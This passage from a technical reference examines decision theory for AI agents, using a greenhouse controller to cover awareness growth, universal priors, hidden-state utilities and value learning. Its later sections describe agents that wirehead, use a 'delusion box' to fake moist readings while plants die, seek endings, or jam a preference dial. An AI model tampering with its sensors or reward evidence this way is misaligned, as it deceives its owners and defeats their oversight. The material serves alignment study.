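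An agent with a universal prior never needs that kind of repair. For the greenhouse controller, a deterministic environment over one hour is a function from {water, wait} to {dry, moist}. There are four such functions, all computable, so the prior gives each a positive weight and covers every link between the actions and the readings. These four functions are the states that the model would construct if the sensor readings were the only consequences.

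### Which ratios should survive?

Keeping the old ratios makes sense if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe a case in which it does. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

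A discovery can itself be evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of someone who is confident he understands a situation, sees another person behave strangely, and judges her irrational. If he then discovers something he had overlooked, he has more reason to think she can justify what she did.

A defender could restrict the rule to discoveries that have no such bearing on the old possibilities. Mahtani (2020, *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*) argues that no formal restriction will work. Suppose you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant.

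If we must preserve every old ratio, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so the second tenant gets zero probability. It seems more sensible to take some probability from both the landlord and Bob, giving each of them, say, 0.4 and the second tenant 0.2. This preserves the ratio between the landlord and Bob, but raises the probability of a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so "lion" also gets 0.5. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same as before, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and tails in place of "a tenant". But the same solution would give heads 0.4 and tails 0.6. Because the coin is fair, heads and tails should stay equal, and all of Stonehenge's probability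 should come from the lion. Steele and Stefánsson formulated a restricted rule that gives a sensible answer for the flat but the wrong one for the coin.

Mahtani thinks the problem comes from describing your initial beliefs without any attitude to the second tenant. Someone visiting the flat for the first time would be only mildly surprised to meet one, while an old friend of Bob and the landlord would be astonished. Neither had thought of a second tenant, so the difference must come from dispositions they already had, such as how they would have bet if asked. On this view, some apparent cases of unawareness involve a probability the person had all along but had never consciously considered.

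These examples count against a general version of the rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley defends. Karni and Vierø apply the rule only to mutually exclusive states, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that it may be defensible in that case. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change when your Awareness Grows?*, challenges a version closer to Karni and Vierø's. In his example, you think a friend is equally likely to be liberal, centrist or conservative, with a probability of 1/3 each, because you have no information about which is more common. You then learn that liberals divide into two kinds. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so if you had known of all four from the start. The probability that your friend is liberal then rises to 1/2, and the probability that they are conservative falls to 1/4.

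The grower can run into the same difficulty. Suppose that before she heard of blight, she would have called a blighted plant wilted. Learning about blight then splits "wilt" into "dry out" and "blight". State 1, in which the plants thrive whatever she does, stays a single state, while states 2 and 3 each become two states and state 4 becomes four, for nine states again. If she keeps her old probabilities, state 1 still has probability 1/4. If she had counted blight as a separate consequence, state 1 would have $(1-p)/4$, and if she followed Pettigrew's reasoning, it would have 1/9. She can't tell from the table of four states which is right, because it doesn't record what she would have called a blighted plant.

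Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages, in which the agent first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her probabilities to the revised set. He argues that a theory of the first stage has to come before any rule for the second. In the greenhouse example, this means deciding whether blight is a kind of wilting before asking which probability ratios to keep.

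### Growth as refinement

De Canson holds that growth in awareness is always refinement, because in orthodox Bayesianism the full set of possibilities represents what is necessarily true, and what is necessarily true can't grow. If the possibilities an agent has named don't cover the full set, the agent must therefore also assign a probability to "none of these", which philosophers call a catch-all.

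In de Canson's example, someone who has never heard of short stories has a wrapped book. They think it could be a novel, poems or something else, and might give these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When they learn about short stories, they split "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller "something else", perhaps with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. The catch-all already covered short stories, so this refines it rather than expanding the overall set of possibilities.

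De Canson argues that people often know enough about a catch-all to give it a principled probability. This is a reply to critics who say that nobody can, because nobody knows what the catch-all contains. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems. Catch-alls are also not uniquely hard to assess, since she may have no idea how likely a novel is relative to poems, even though she knows exactly what both are.

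Both of Mahtani's cases fit this picture if the initial beliefs give some probability to the possibilities that the descriptions left out. In the flat case, the probabilities might have been 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for someone else. In the coin case, they might have been 0.5 for heads, 0.45 for a lion and 0.05 for another design on the tails side. Naming the new possibility changes none of these numbers. But the refinement view doesn't explain where the 0.2 and the 0.05 came from. De Canson aims to represent growth in awareness and leaves open which rules should govern the probabilities.

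### Which outcomes a universal prior covers

A universal prior gives probabilities to a large class of outcomes. The following test for which outcomes are included is this reference's own analysis. An outcome is included if the complete history of actions and percepts determines whether it occurred. The prior then gives it a probability under each policy, even if nobody has named it. If two situations could have the same complete history but differ in the outcome, the prior gives it no probability.

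For a period of $T$ hours, let $f(h_T)$ be 1 if the outcome occurs in the history $h_T$ and 0 if it doesn't. Its probability under the policy $\pi$ is

$$P^{\pi}(f)=\sum_{h_T} f(h_T)\,\xi^{\pi}(h_T)$$

Suppose the greenhouse owner coins the term "dry spell" for two or more dry readings in a row. Over three hours, three of the eight possible strings of readings contain a dry spell: dry-dry-dry, dry-dry-moist and moist-dry-dry. Suppose also that the readings are independent under the mixture, with a 0.6 chance of a dry reading after waiting and 0.1 after watering. If the controller waits every hour, the probability of a dry spell is 0.216 + 0.144 + 0.144 = 0.504. If it waters every hour, the probability is 0.001 + 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.019.

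The controller had these probabilities before the owner coined the term. The eight strings can form 256 different groups, and the controller has a probability for every group under each policy. Naming a group changes none of these probabilities, so their ratios stay the same without any special rule. The controller is like Mahtani's visitor, who had never thought of a second tenant but would have known how to bet on one.

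However, the universal prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of a dry spell and of no dry spell may add up to less than one. If the history is infinite, the function must also be measurable, which roughly means that one can construct the outcome from events that each depend on only a finite part of the history. "The soil is dry infinitely often" meets this condition.

Mildew on the leaves fails the test. The controller's only sensor is in the soil, and the same string of readings could come from a greenhouse with or without mildew. Suppose mildewed plants draw less water, so the soil dries more slowly. Slow drying is then evidence of mildew, but only for someone who already has a probability for mildew and some idea of how it affects the soil. The mixture assigns probabilities only to readings, so the controller could predict slow drying perfectly without having any probability that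 the cause was mildew rather than cool weather.

An environment is only an assignment of probabilities to percepts, and the assignment itself doesn't distinguish mildewed leaves from healthy ones. Some programs in the mixture might simulate leaves to produce their readings, but a program that simulates no leaves can compute the same assignment.

Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) can be used to show how little the old probabilities constrain beliefs about such an outcome. In his example, a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient has to split C's probability between the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8, and then condition on the test result. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. He could have split C's probability differently,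 but A must remain twice as likely as B, because the news rules out no part of either.

That constraint disappears when the new evidence contains no old event except the impossible one. Mildew is such evidence if every history is compatible with both its presence and its absence. Suppose the controller gives a moist reading a probability of 0.9, and someone then tells it that the leaves have mildew. The 0.9 could move to any value between 0 and 1 without violating Piermont's rule, depending on how the controller extended its old probabilities.

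Whether an outcome passes the test depends on the percept set. If the owner installs a camera that reports "mildew" or "clear", then "the camera reports mildew" becomes a function of the history. The presence of mildew becomes a function of the history only if the camera is never wrong. The old environments assign no probability to the camera's symbols, so the designer must either build a new mixture or have reserved percept symbols in advance, as with new actions.

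With enough percept symbols, an agent can also expect something new without knowing what it will be. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers a decision-maker who samples objects of kinds she has never heard of. She can't name the kinds in advance, but she can assign a probability to the next object being unlike all earlier ones. In one family of rules, after $T$ samples containing $k$ different kinds, this probability is

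$$\frac{\alpha k+\theta}{T+\theta}$$

The parameter $\theta$ reflects how strongly she expects novelty at first, and $\alpha$ reflects how much past novelty makes her expect more. If $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the chance that the tenth sample is of a new kind is one in ten. It rises to three in ten if $\alpha=0.5$ and the first nine samples contained four kinds.

If a camera gives each kind of insect its own symbol, "the next insect is of a new kind" is a function of the history, so a universal prior gives it a probability too. But a grower also needs to know whether the new insect eats tomatoes or pollinates them.

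### Small worlds

An agent may have a probability for every outcome on its list and still choose badly because the list is too coarse. Leonard Savage raised this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He describes a man choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his money. The convertible is worth more if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and buying either car is a mistake if he is about to face a financial emergency. Owning the convertible is a certain consequence in the coarse description, which Savage calls a small world, but in a finer description it is an act with uncertain consequences.

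A finer description can reverse a preference. In the original calculation, watering gave a moist reading with probability 0.9 and was worth 0.7, while waiting was worth 0.4. Now suppose the owner learns that moist soil may be waterlogged, which harms the roots. She values soil that is moist but not waterlogged at 1 and waterlogged soil at −0.5. After watering, one third of the moist cases are waterlogged, and after waiting none are. Watering is then worth

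$$0.6\times1+0.3\times(-0.5)-0.2=0.25$$

Waiting is still worth 0.4, so it is now the better choice.

The probabilities of "moist" and "dry" are the same as before, but the value of "moist" now depends on the action. It is still worth 1 after waiting, but after watering it is a gamble worth 0.5 on average. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery never changes how an agent ranks lotteries over the consequences she already knew. That is reasonable for consequences that the discovery doesn't split, but this one splits "moist" into two consequences with different values.

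A coarse description can still lose nothing if the value of each coarse consequence is the average value of the finer ones it contains, and that average is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Suppose one third of the moist cases were waterlogged whether or not the controller watered. A moist reading would then be worth 0.5 either way. Watering would be worth 0.25 and waiting 0.2, so the owner could correct the value of "moist" and keep using it without separating out the waterlogged cases.

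Even when the averages differ, the error may be too small to matter. The original gap between watering and waiting was 0.3, so a refinement that changes the value of each act by less than 0.15 can't reverse the choice. But an agent unaware of waterlogging can't calculate how much it would change those values. At best, she can judge from experience how often such surprises have mattered.

Savage's own defence was that nobody can plan a whole life in full detail, so people have to treat some decisions in isolation. He thought choosing a suitable small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and he offered no general criterion for it.

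An ideal agent with a universal prior has less need of that defence, because it can calculate with complete histories. If waterlogging occurred exactly when there were four moist readings in a row, the controller would already have a probability for it, and the designer would only need to change the utility function. But if waterlogging left no reliable trace in the readings, even a complete history would be a coarse consequence in Savage's sense. A full day of moist readings could mean healthy roots or rotting ones, and the controller would have no finer description to tell them apart.

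## Features an agent could value but predictions do not fix

The greenhouse owner wants live plants, but her controller receives only soil readings. Somebody has to write a utility function that links the two, and how much the universal prior leaves undetermined depends on what that function takes as input.

### What a utility function takes as its input

The simplest input is a reward. The owner could type in a score between 0 and 1 every hour, and the controller would try to maximize the total. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares this kind of agent with three others. A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations first meet some condition, such as ten moist readings in a row. A prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that rule out as many hypotheses as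 possible.

All these agents calculate utility from the history, as the greenhouse controller does when it counts moist readings and subtracts the cost of watering. But the owner wants moist readings only because they usually go with healthy roots.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposes calculating utility from a model of what lies behind the observations. He gives his dogs as an example. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs and not about the silence, and he judges how they are doing from his mental model. An agent built on this plan first looks for the program $q_0$ that best explains its history $h$, allowing for the program's length. The program has internal states that the agent never observes. If $z$ is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

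$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Suppose the controller's best program has an internal variable for mildew. Given the readings so far, the program assigns mildew a probability of 0.25. If clean leaves are worth 1 and mildewed leaves 0, the history is worth 0.75. This value is still one number per history, but it now depends on how the program describes things the controller can't see.

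The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so she can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard suggests that she supply a specification, such as a description or some photographs of a person called John Smith, and that the agent look for a matching structure in the model it learns. The search may find no match or several. Hibbard thinks a model-based utility function is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. He adds that other utility functions face much the same difficulty, since a reward signal that accurately guides an agent's actions already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment.

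| Input to the utility function | In the greenhouse | What the designer supplies besides the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The owner's hourly score | A source of rewards |
| Observations | The number of moist readings | A score for each string of readings |
| Histories | Moist readings, less the cost of watering | A score for each history, including those that stop |
| Hidden states | The health of the roots | A way to find roots in a program, and weights for programs that predict alike |

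### Histories that stop

Some programs in the universal mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of a history's possible continuations add up to less than the probability of the history itself. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if this shortfall is treated as the probability that the history ends there, the mixture defines a unique probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. An agent that interprets the shortfall this way needs a utility for histories that end, but the prior gives only their probability.

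In the greenhouse, a history might end after forty readings because the sensor's battery has died, somebody has demolished the building, or the program that generates the readings is stuck in a loop. The mixture doesn't distinguish these cases, though the owner would care a great deal which one had happened.

Wyeth and Hutter show how the ending enters the calculation with an environment they call "perilous". At each step the agent chooses action 1, which pays a reward of 1, or action 2, which pays a reward of 2. Whenever it chooses action 2, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. If the agent always chooses action 1, it certainly gets every reward. If it always chooses action 2, it gets the $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$. The two policies are worth

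$$V_1=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1,\qquad V_2=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23$$

so always choosing action 1 is better.

In this comparison, everything after the end is worth zero. Suppose instead, in an extension original to this reference, that an ending adds a fixed utility $D$, which could be positive if the owner is glad to be rid of the greenhouse. The agent that always chooses action 2 is certain to reach an ending eventually, so its policy is now worth $2/3+D$. The other policy never reaches an ending and is still worth 1. The ranking reverses when $D$ exceeds 1/3, although no probability has changed.

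With a positive $D$, neither policy is the best available. An agent that chooses action 1 for $n$ steps and action 2 from then on gets

$$1+D-\frac{2^{-n}}{3}$$

This grows with $n$, so an agent always does better by waiting one more step before trying to bring about an ending. But an agent that waits forever gets only 1, so no policy is best. The utility function is again discontinuous, because an ending adds $D$ however late it comes. If the designer discounts $D$ in the same way as the rewards, a best policy exists again, but then always choosing action 2 beats always choosing action 1 only when $D$ exceeds 1.

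Setting $D$ to zero is also a substantive choice. If no history ended, the designer could subtract 2 from every reward without affecting the ranking of policies. In the perilous environment, the same subtraction would make the rewards −1 and 0, so always choosing action 1 would be worth −1 and always choosing action 2 would be worth 0. An agent that previously avoided the end would now seek it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are negative.

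In Wyeth and Hutter's other interpretation, the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it over longer histories and values a policy by the worst case. The only rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that always choosing action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. By this reference's calculation it is worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy. If the designer adds a reward of 0 to the percept set, the worst continuation gives 0 at every later step and the value drops back to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

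Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that either reading is correct. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death, and they say that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The designer therefore has to decide what an ending is worth, or how to treat ignorance about it, and can't settle either question from percepts.

### Programs that predict alike

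With hidden states, the prior can leave a decision open even if no history ever ends. Suppose that two programs, $q_1$ and $q_2$, give the same probability to every string of percepts under every sequence of actions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(q_1\mid h)}{P(q_2\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid q_1)}{P(h\mid q_2)}\times\frac{P(q_1)}{P(q_2)}=\frac{P(q_1)}{P(q_2)}$$

The odds between the programs do not change, whatever the agent does and observes. If the programs differ in something the agent values, the best action may depend on those odds.

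For a case constructed for this reference, suppose there is a tank of water under the greenhouse floor and that the controller has had an action "drain" from the start. Draining the tank frees some storage space, which is worth 1. Under the *plain program*, the tank holds only water. Under the *newt program*, a colony of newts lives in it, and draining kills them. The owner values the newts at 5. They have no effect on the soil, so both programs predict the same readings whatever the controller does. If $w$ is the weight of the newt program and $1-w$ that of the plain program, the expected utility of draining is

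$$(1-w)\times 1+w\times(1-5)=1-5w$$

Leaving the tank alone is worth zero. Draining it is worth −0.5 at $w=0.3$ and 0.5 at $w=0.1$, so the controller should leave the tank alone in the first case and drain it in the second. The better action changes at $w=0.2$, and further readings would not change $w$.

An agent could get $w$ from the lengths of the two programs. The newt program has to describe newts as well as everything the plain program describes, so it is probably longer. If it is ten bits longer, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it, and the controller drains the tank. So a preference for short programs favours worlds in which nothing is hidden, and no evidence can correct that preference here.

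The program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. An unlucky choice does only limited harm to predictions, but it permanently affects the decision about the newts. On a machine where the newt program was two bits longer relative to the plain program, $w$ would be just under 0.1 instead of 0.3, which would reverse the decision.

Hibbard's method gives a different answer because it uses only the most probable program. At $w=0.3$ that is the plain program, so the controller ignores the newts and drains the tank, even though the average over both programs is negative. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on Hibbard's proposal, warns that an agent needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. But in the greenhouse both programs predict every reading equally well, so predictive accuracy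 doesn't favour either.

A mixture over environments, the form that AIXI uses, contains even less. The two programs compute the same environment, so they count as a single hypothesis with a single weight, and no number in the mixture corresponds to $w$. A controller that keeps separate weights for the programs is aware of the newts but can't learn whether they exist, while one that keeps only the environments doesn't represent the distinction and so is unaware of the newts, on the strict reading of the completeness argument's first premise.

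### Should an undetectable difference matter?

A defender of the completeness argument may reply that if the newts can never affect anything the controller observes, the controller has no reason to care about them. On this view, two situations with the same observations are equally good, and a utility function that assigns them different values rests on a confusion.

Ring and Orseau's *delusion box* shows what can go wrong with a utility function that follows this advice. The box represents any way an agent could rewrite its own observations. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs whatever program the agent sends it. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. The greenhouse controller, for example, might find a way to make the sensor line read "moist" regardless of the soil.

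A reward-seeking agent can make the box deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect score if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

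$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work pays 0.7 on average, a probability of about 0.77 is enough.

A goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence. If it could fake the observations that count as success in three steps, but would need ten steps to reach the goal honestly, the confidence threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent would program the box to output something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box constantly, since it can't learn anything new about the world from the box. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

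The plants could die while the controller reads "moist" forever. By the defender's standard, nothing would have gone wrong, because the observations would be the same as those from a thriving greenhouse. The owner would disagree, and the utility function was supposed to express her goal.

The delusion box refutes the view that only observations matter, but the defender could reply that value depends on the whole history, which includes the agent's actions. The instruction that programs the box is one of those actions, and a designer who knew which instructions tamper with the sensor could penalise them. The newts are a counterexample to this broader view, because the history is the same whether or not they exist. They are hidden from the controller only because of the sensor it happens to have, and the owner could lift the floor and look at them, so the controller's inability to detect them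 is a poor reason for her not to care about them. The objection that undetectable differences don't matter is stronger when nobody could ever detect them.

Hibbard shows by example that an agent whose utility depends on hidden states can have a reason to refuse the box. Three hidden on–off variables in his environment follow a repeating cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of disruption at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It could overwrite both observations, but it leaves them alone because it would otherwise lose track of the cycle after a disruption and guess less accurately. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent that has learned the cycle needs no further observations.

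Some utility functions on hidden states are also unsafe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) constructs one that scores the reward signal after the agent has tampered with it. The signal is part of the state of the world, but the agent gets the most utility by fixing it at 1. A utility function on hidden states helps only if it refers to the right states, and the agent may then need odds that its evidence can't correct, like those for the newts.

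### Noticing a property

So far the owner has known that she values the newts. People also come to value things they had never considered, and this can change their choices without changing any forecast. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives a formal account of this.

In their model, a person forms preferences by attending to some of the properties of the alternatives. The set of properties she attends to is her *motivational state*. A fixed *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, underlies her changing preferences. She prefers one alternative to another if the properties she attends to in the first rank higher than those she attends to in the second.

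They illustrate the model with four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. Suppose the weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither.

| Properties she attends to | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Neither | All four tie |
| Sweetness | Both sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
| Health | Both healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
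| Both | Sweet and healthy; healthy only; sweet only; neither |

While an agent thinks only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When she also thinks about health, her preference reverses. She may have known all along which cake was healthy, and her weighing relation, which ranks combinations of features, hasn't changed.

The model rests on two axioms. A person is indifferent between alternatives if they have the same properties among those she attends to, and noticing another property that neither alternative has doesn't change her preference between them. Dietrich and List prove that these axioms hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates all her preferences, provided that whenever she could attend to either of two sets of properties, she could also attend to just their overlap.

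Suppose the greenhouse owner has never thought about animals in the tank. Once she does, "kills newts" becomes one of the properties she considers. Draining has this property but watering and waiting don't, so her preference between those two should stay the same. The axioms don't determine how far draining falls in her ranking, which depends on how the weighing relation ranks a combination of properties she has never had to consider.

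A standard theorist might redescribe any such change as ordinary learning, in which the owner always had fixed preferences over very detailed outcomes and only revised their probabilities. Dietrich and List object that Bayesian learning can't raise an outcome's probability from zero, so on this account she can't have been unaware of the outcome beforehand. Bayesian learning also only narrows the set of possibilities, whereas people go back and forth between preferences as their attention shifts. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would focus on the tempting properties of wine and his preference would reverse. An earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009), also starts from the idea that experience can change what someone wants without giving them new information.

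In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best action can change while her predictions stay the same. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who considers only her own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose she also considers the other player's payoffs, which she already knew, and adds them to her own. Cooperating is now always better, because it gives a total of 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other defects.

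The weighing relation covers only the properties on the modeller's list, and the agent's preferences determine it only for combinations that the agent could compare in some possible motivational state. These limits count against a defender who treats the relation as the agent's complete set of values, present before the agent noticed anything, even though Dietrich and List allow it to be only a disposition to prefer some combinations to others. In an alternative reading that Dietrich and List call the "double-ontology" account, the agent has a coarser set of alternatives than the modeller, as when someone sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white. The agent's values can be complete over the coarser set while leaving out distinctions in the finer one.

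The owner may be disposed to care about newts even if nothing has triggered that disposition yet. The controller has only the utility function somebody wrote for it, and if that function has no term for newts, attending to them won't add one.

### A prior over all utility functions

The obvious repair is to treat values in the way that the universal prior treats beliefs, and give positive weight to every utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent along these lines. As LessWrong's *value learning* explains, the agent resembles AIXI but considers all possible utility functions, weighted by their probability given the history. In the notation used so far, and for a fixed period, it looks for the policy with the highest value of

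$$\sum_h \xi^{\pi}(h)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $U$ ranges over the utility functions, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one given the history $h$. Such an agent can be uncertain about its values and act to learn more about them, so it seems no value could be missing.

But the functions in this formula take histories as input, so any such function gives a history the same score whether or not the tank contains newts. A function can penalize draining the tank because newts might be there, but the size of the penalty would depend on $w$. If the functions took hidden states as input instead, the controller would again need the relative probabilities of programs that make the same predictions. A prior over utility functions therefore can't capture distinctions that are missing from the functions' inputs.

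The agent also needs a rule for $P(U\mid h)$, which determines what counts as evidence about values. Suppose the controller gives equal weight to a utility function that rewards moist soil and one that rewards dry soil, and the owner then turns a dial towards "dry". Under a rule where she turns the dial towards what she wants nine times in ten, the probability of the dry-soil function rises to 0.9. Under a rule where the dial is wired backwards, so that it points away from what she wants nine times in ten, the probability falls to 0.1. Under a rule where the dial is unrelated to what she wants, it stays at 0.5. The history and the pool of utility functions are the same in all three cases. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the related point that the probability distribution over utility functions already defines which actions and observations may change the agent's values.

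A badly chosen rule gives the agent a reason to interfere with the evidence. If the dial's position determines which utility function is right, and moist soil is easier to produce than dry soil, the controller can raise its score by jamming the dial at "moist". Everitt and Hutter discuss agents that shift the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of value-learning agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

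Simplicity can't replace the evidence rule. The pool contains the negative of every utility function in it, and a short instruction to change the sign turns a program for one into a program for the other. If each function had the same weight as its negative, they would cancel out and every policy would have an expected utility of zero. In practice the weights would differ by a few bits, in a direction that depends on the programming language. The agent needs some other way to determine which sign is right, and the most natural candidate is what people do.

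### Separating preferences from planning

*What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as the attempt to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. Researchers call the general technique inverse reinforcement learning. It usually assumes that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people make systematic mistakes, and a learner that takes a mistake for a preference will learn the wrong values.

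In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the learner has to infer both a person's reward function $R$ and her *planner* $p$. The reward function gives a value to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The learner already knows exactly what she would do in every state, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. Any pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)$ equals her policy fits her behaviour perfectly.

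For any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed behaviour. The trivial planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy that the learner observed, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add an earlier result about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the largest possible.

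Suppose a gardener waters whenever the soil is dry and otherwise waits. This example is made up for this reference and follows the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss.

| What she wants | How she plans | What a helper with her reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moist soil | Sensibly, with ordinary mistakes | Keep the soil moist |
| Dry soil | By doing what a sensible planner would do for the opposite goal | Dry the soil out |
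| Nothing | By a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| To perform exactly the acts she performs | By taking the best immediate reward | Copy her |

The main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. In every pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The routine in the third row consists of the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward function, which makes it almost as simple as any pair that fits can be. The fourth row is almost as simple, since a short program can use the policy to give 1 to each action it chooses and 0 to every other.

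The second row comes from changing two signs. Define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, so that it does for any goal what $p$ would do for the opposite goal. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces the same policy as $(p,R)$, and its description is only a few bits longer or shorter. Even a five-bit difference would make the odds 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter pair. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and no amount of observed behaviour can change the odds.

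The result requires a "reasonable" language, in which these small changes take only short programs. A language could instead describe the correct pair with a single symbol and give every other pair a very long description, but its designer would have to know the correct pair already.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of someone's planning has to include the strength of each of her biases. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and with the order of the questions. So the sensible pair seems to contain information that isn't in the policy. The evidence for this is mostly qualitative,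 and someone could still find a simple way to derive the sensible pair. Even then, the pair with both signs reversed would be about as simple.

The newt example raised the same difficulty, because its hypotheses made identical predictions about every possible observation but implied different actions. A prior over all pairs of reward functions and planners would include the correct pair, but the evidence would give the learner no reason to act on that pair rather than its opposite.

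People nevertheless judge one another's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

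Later answers have mostly tried to supply assumptions of this kind. One early attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts by assuming that the person is noisily rational, meaning she usually but not always picks the better option. It then adjusts the model of her planning to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The starting point acts as a normative assumption because it favours nearly rational planners over planners that do the opposite of what a rational one would.

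*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the related problem of inferring values that a person has never had a chance to show. You probably don't want a scorpion in your bedroom, even if you have never had to run away from one. A learner would have to predict this value from what it already knows about you. The paper proposes to do this by extending Bayesian models of how people understand one another's minds, using prior information about a person's values and beliefs to narrow down the explanations of her behaviour. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify a person's values.

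The approach might also infer values that a person hasn't noticed she holds. A gardener who has never thought about newts has shown no preference about them, but she may have left the frogs in her pond alone for years. A learner could infer that she would spare newts too, provided that it already attributed this to kindness rather than habit.

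## When the model behind a goal is replaced

The greenhouse owner's values may stay fixed while the model she used to express them changes. Suppose she writes a model of the greenhouse that includes roots, and a utility function that rewards healthy ones. This is easier than searching for roots inside a program the controller has learned, but it works only while the controller keeps her model. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. When the controller replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal stated in the old one may become undefined.

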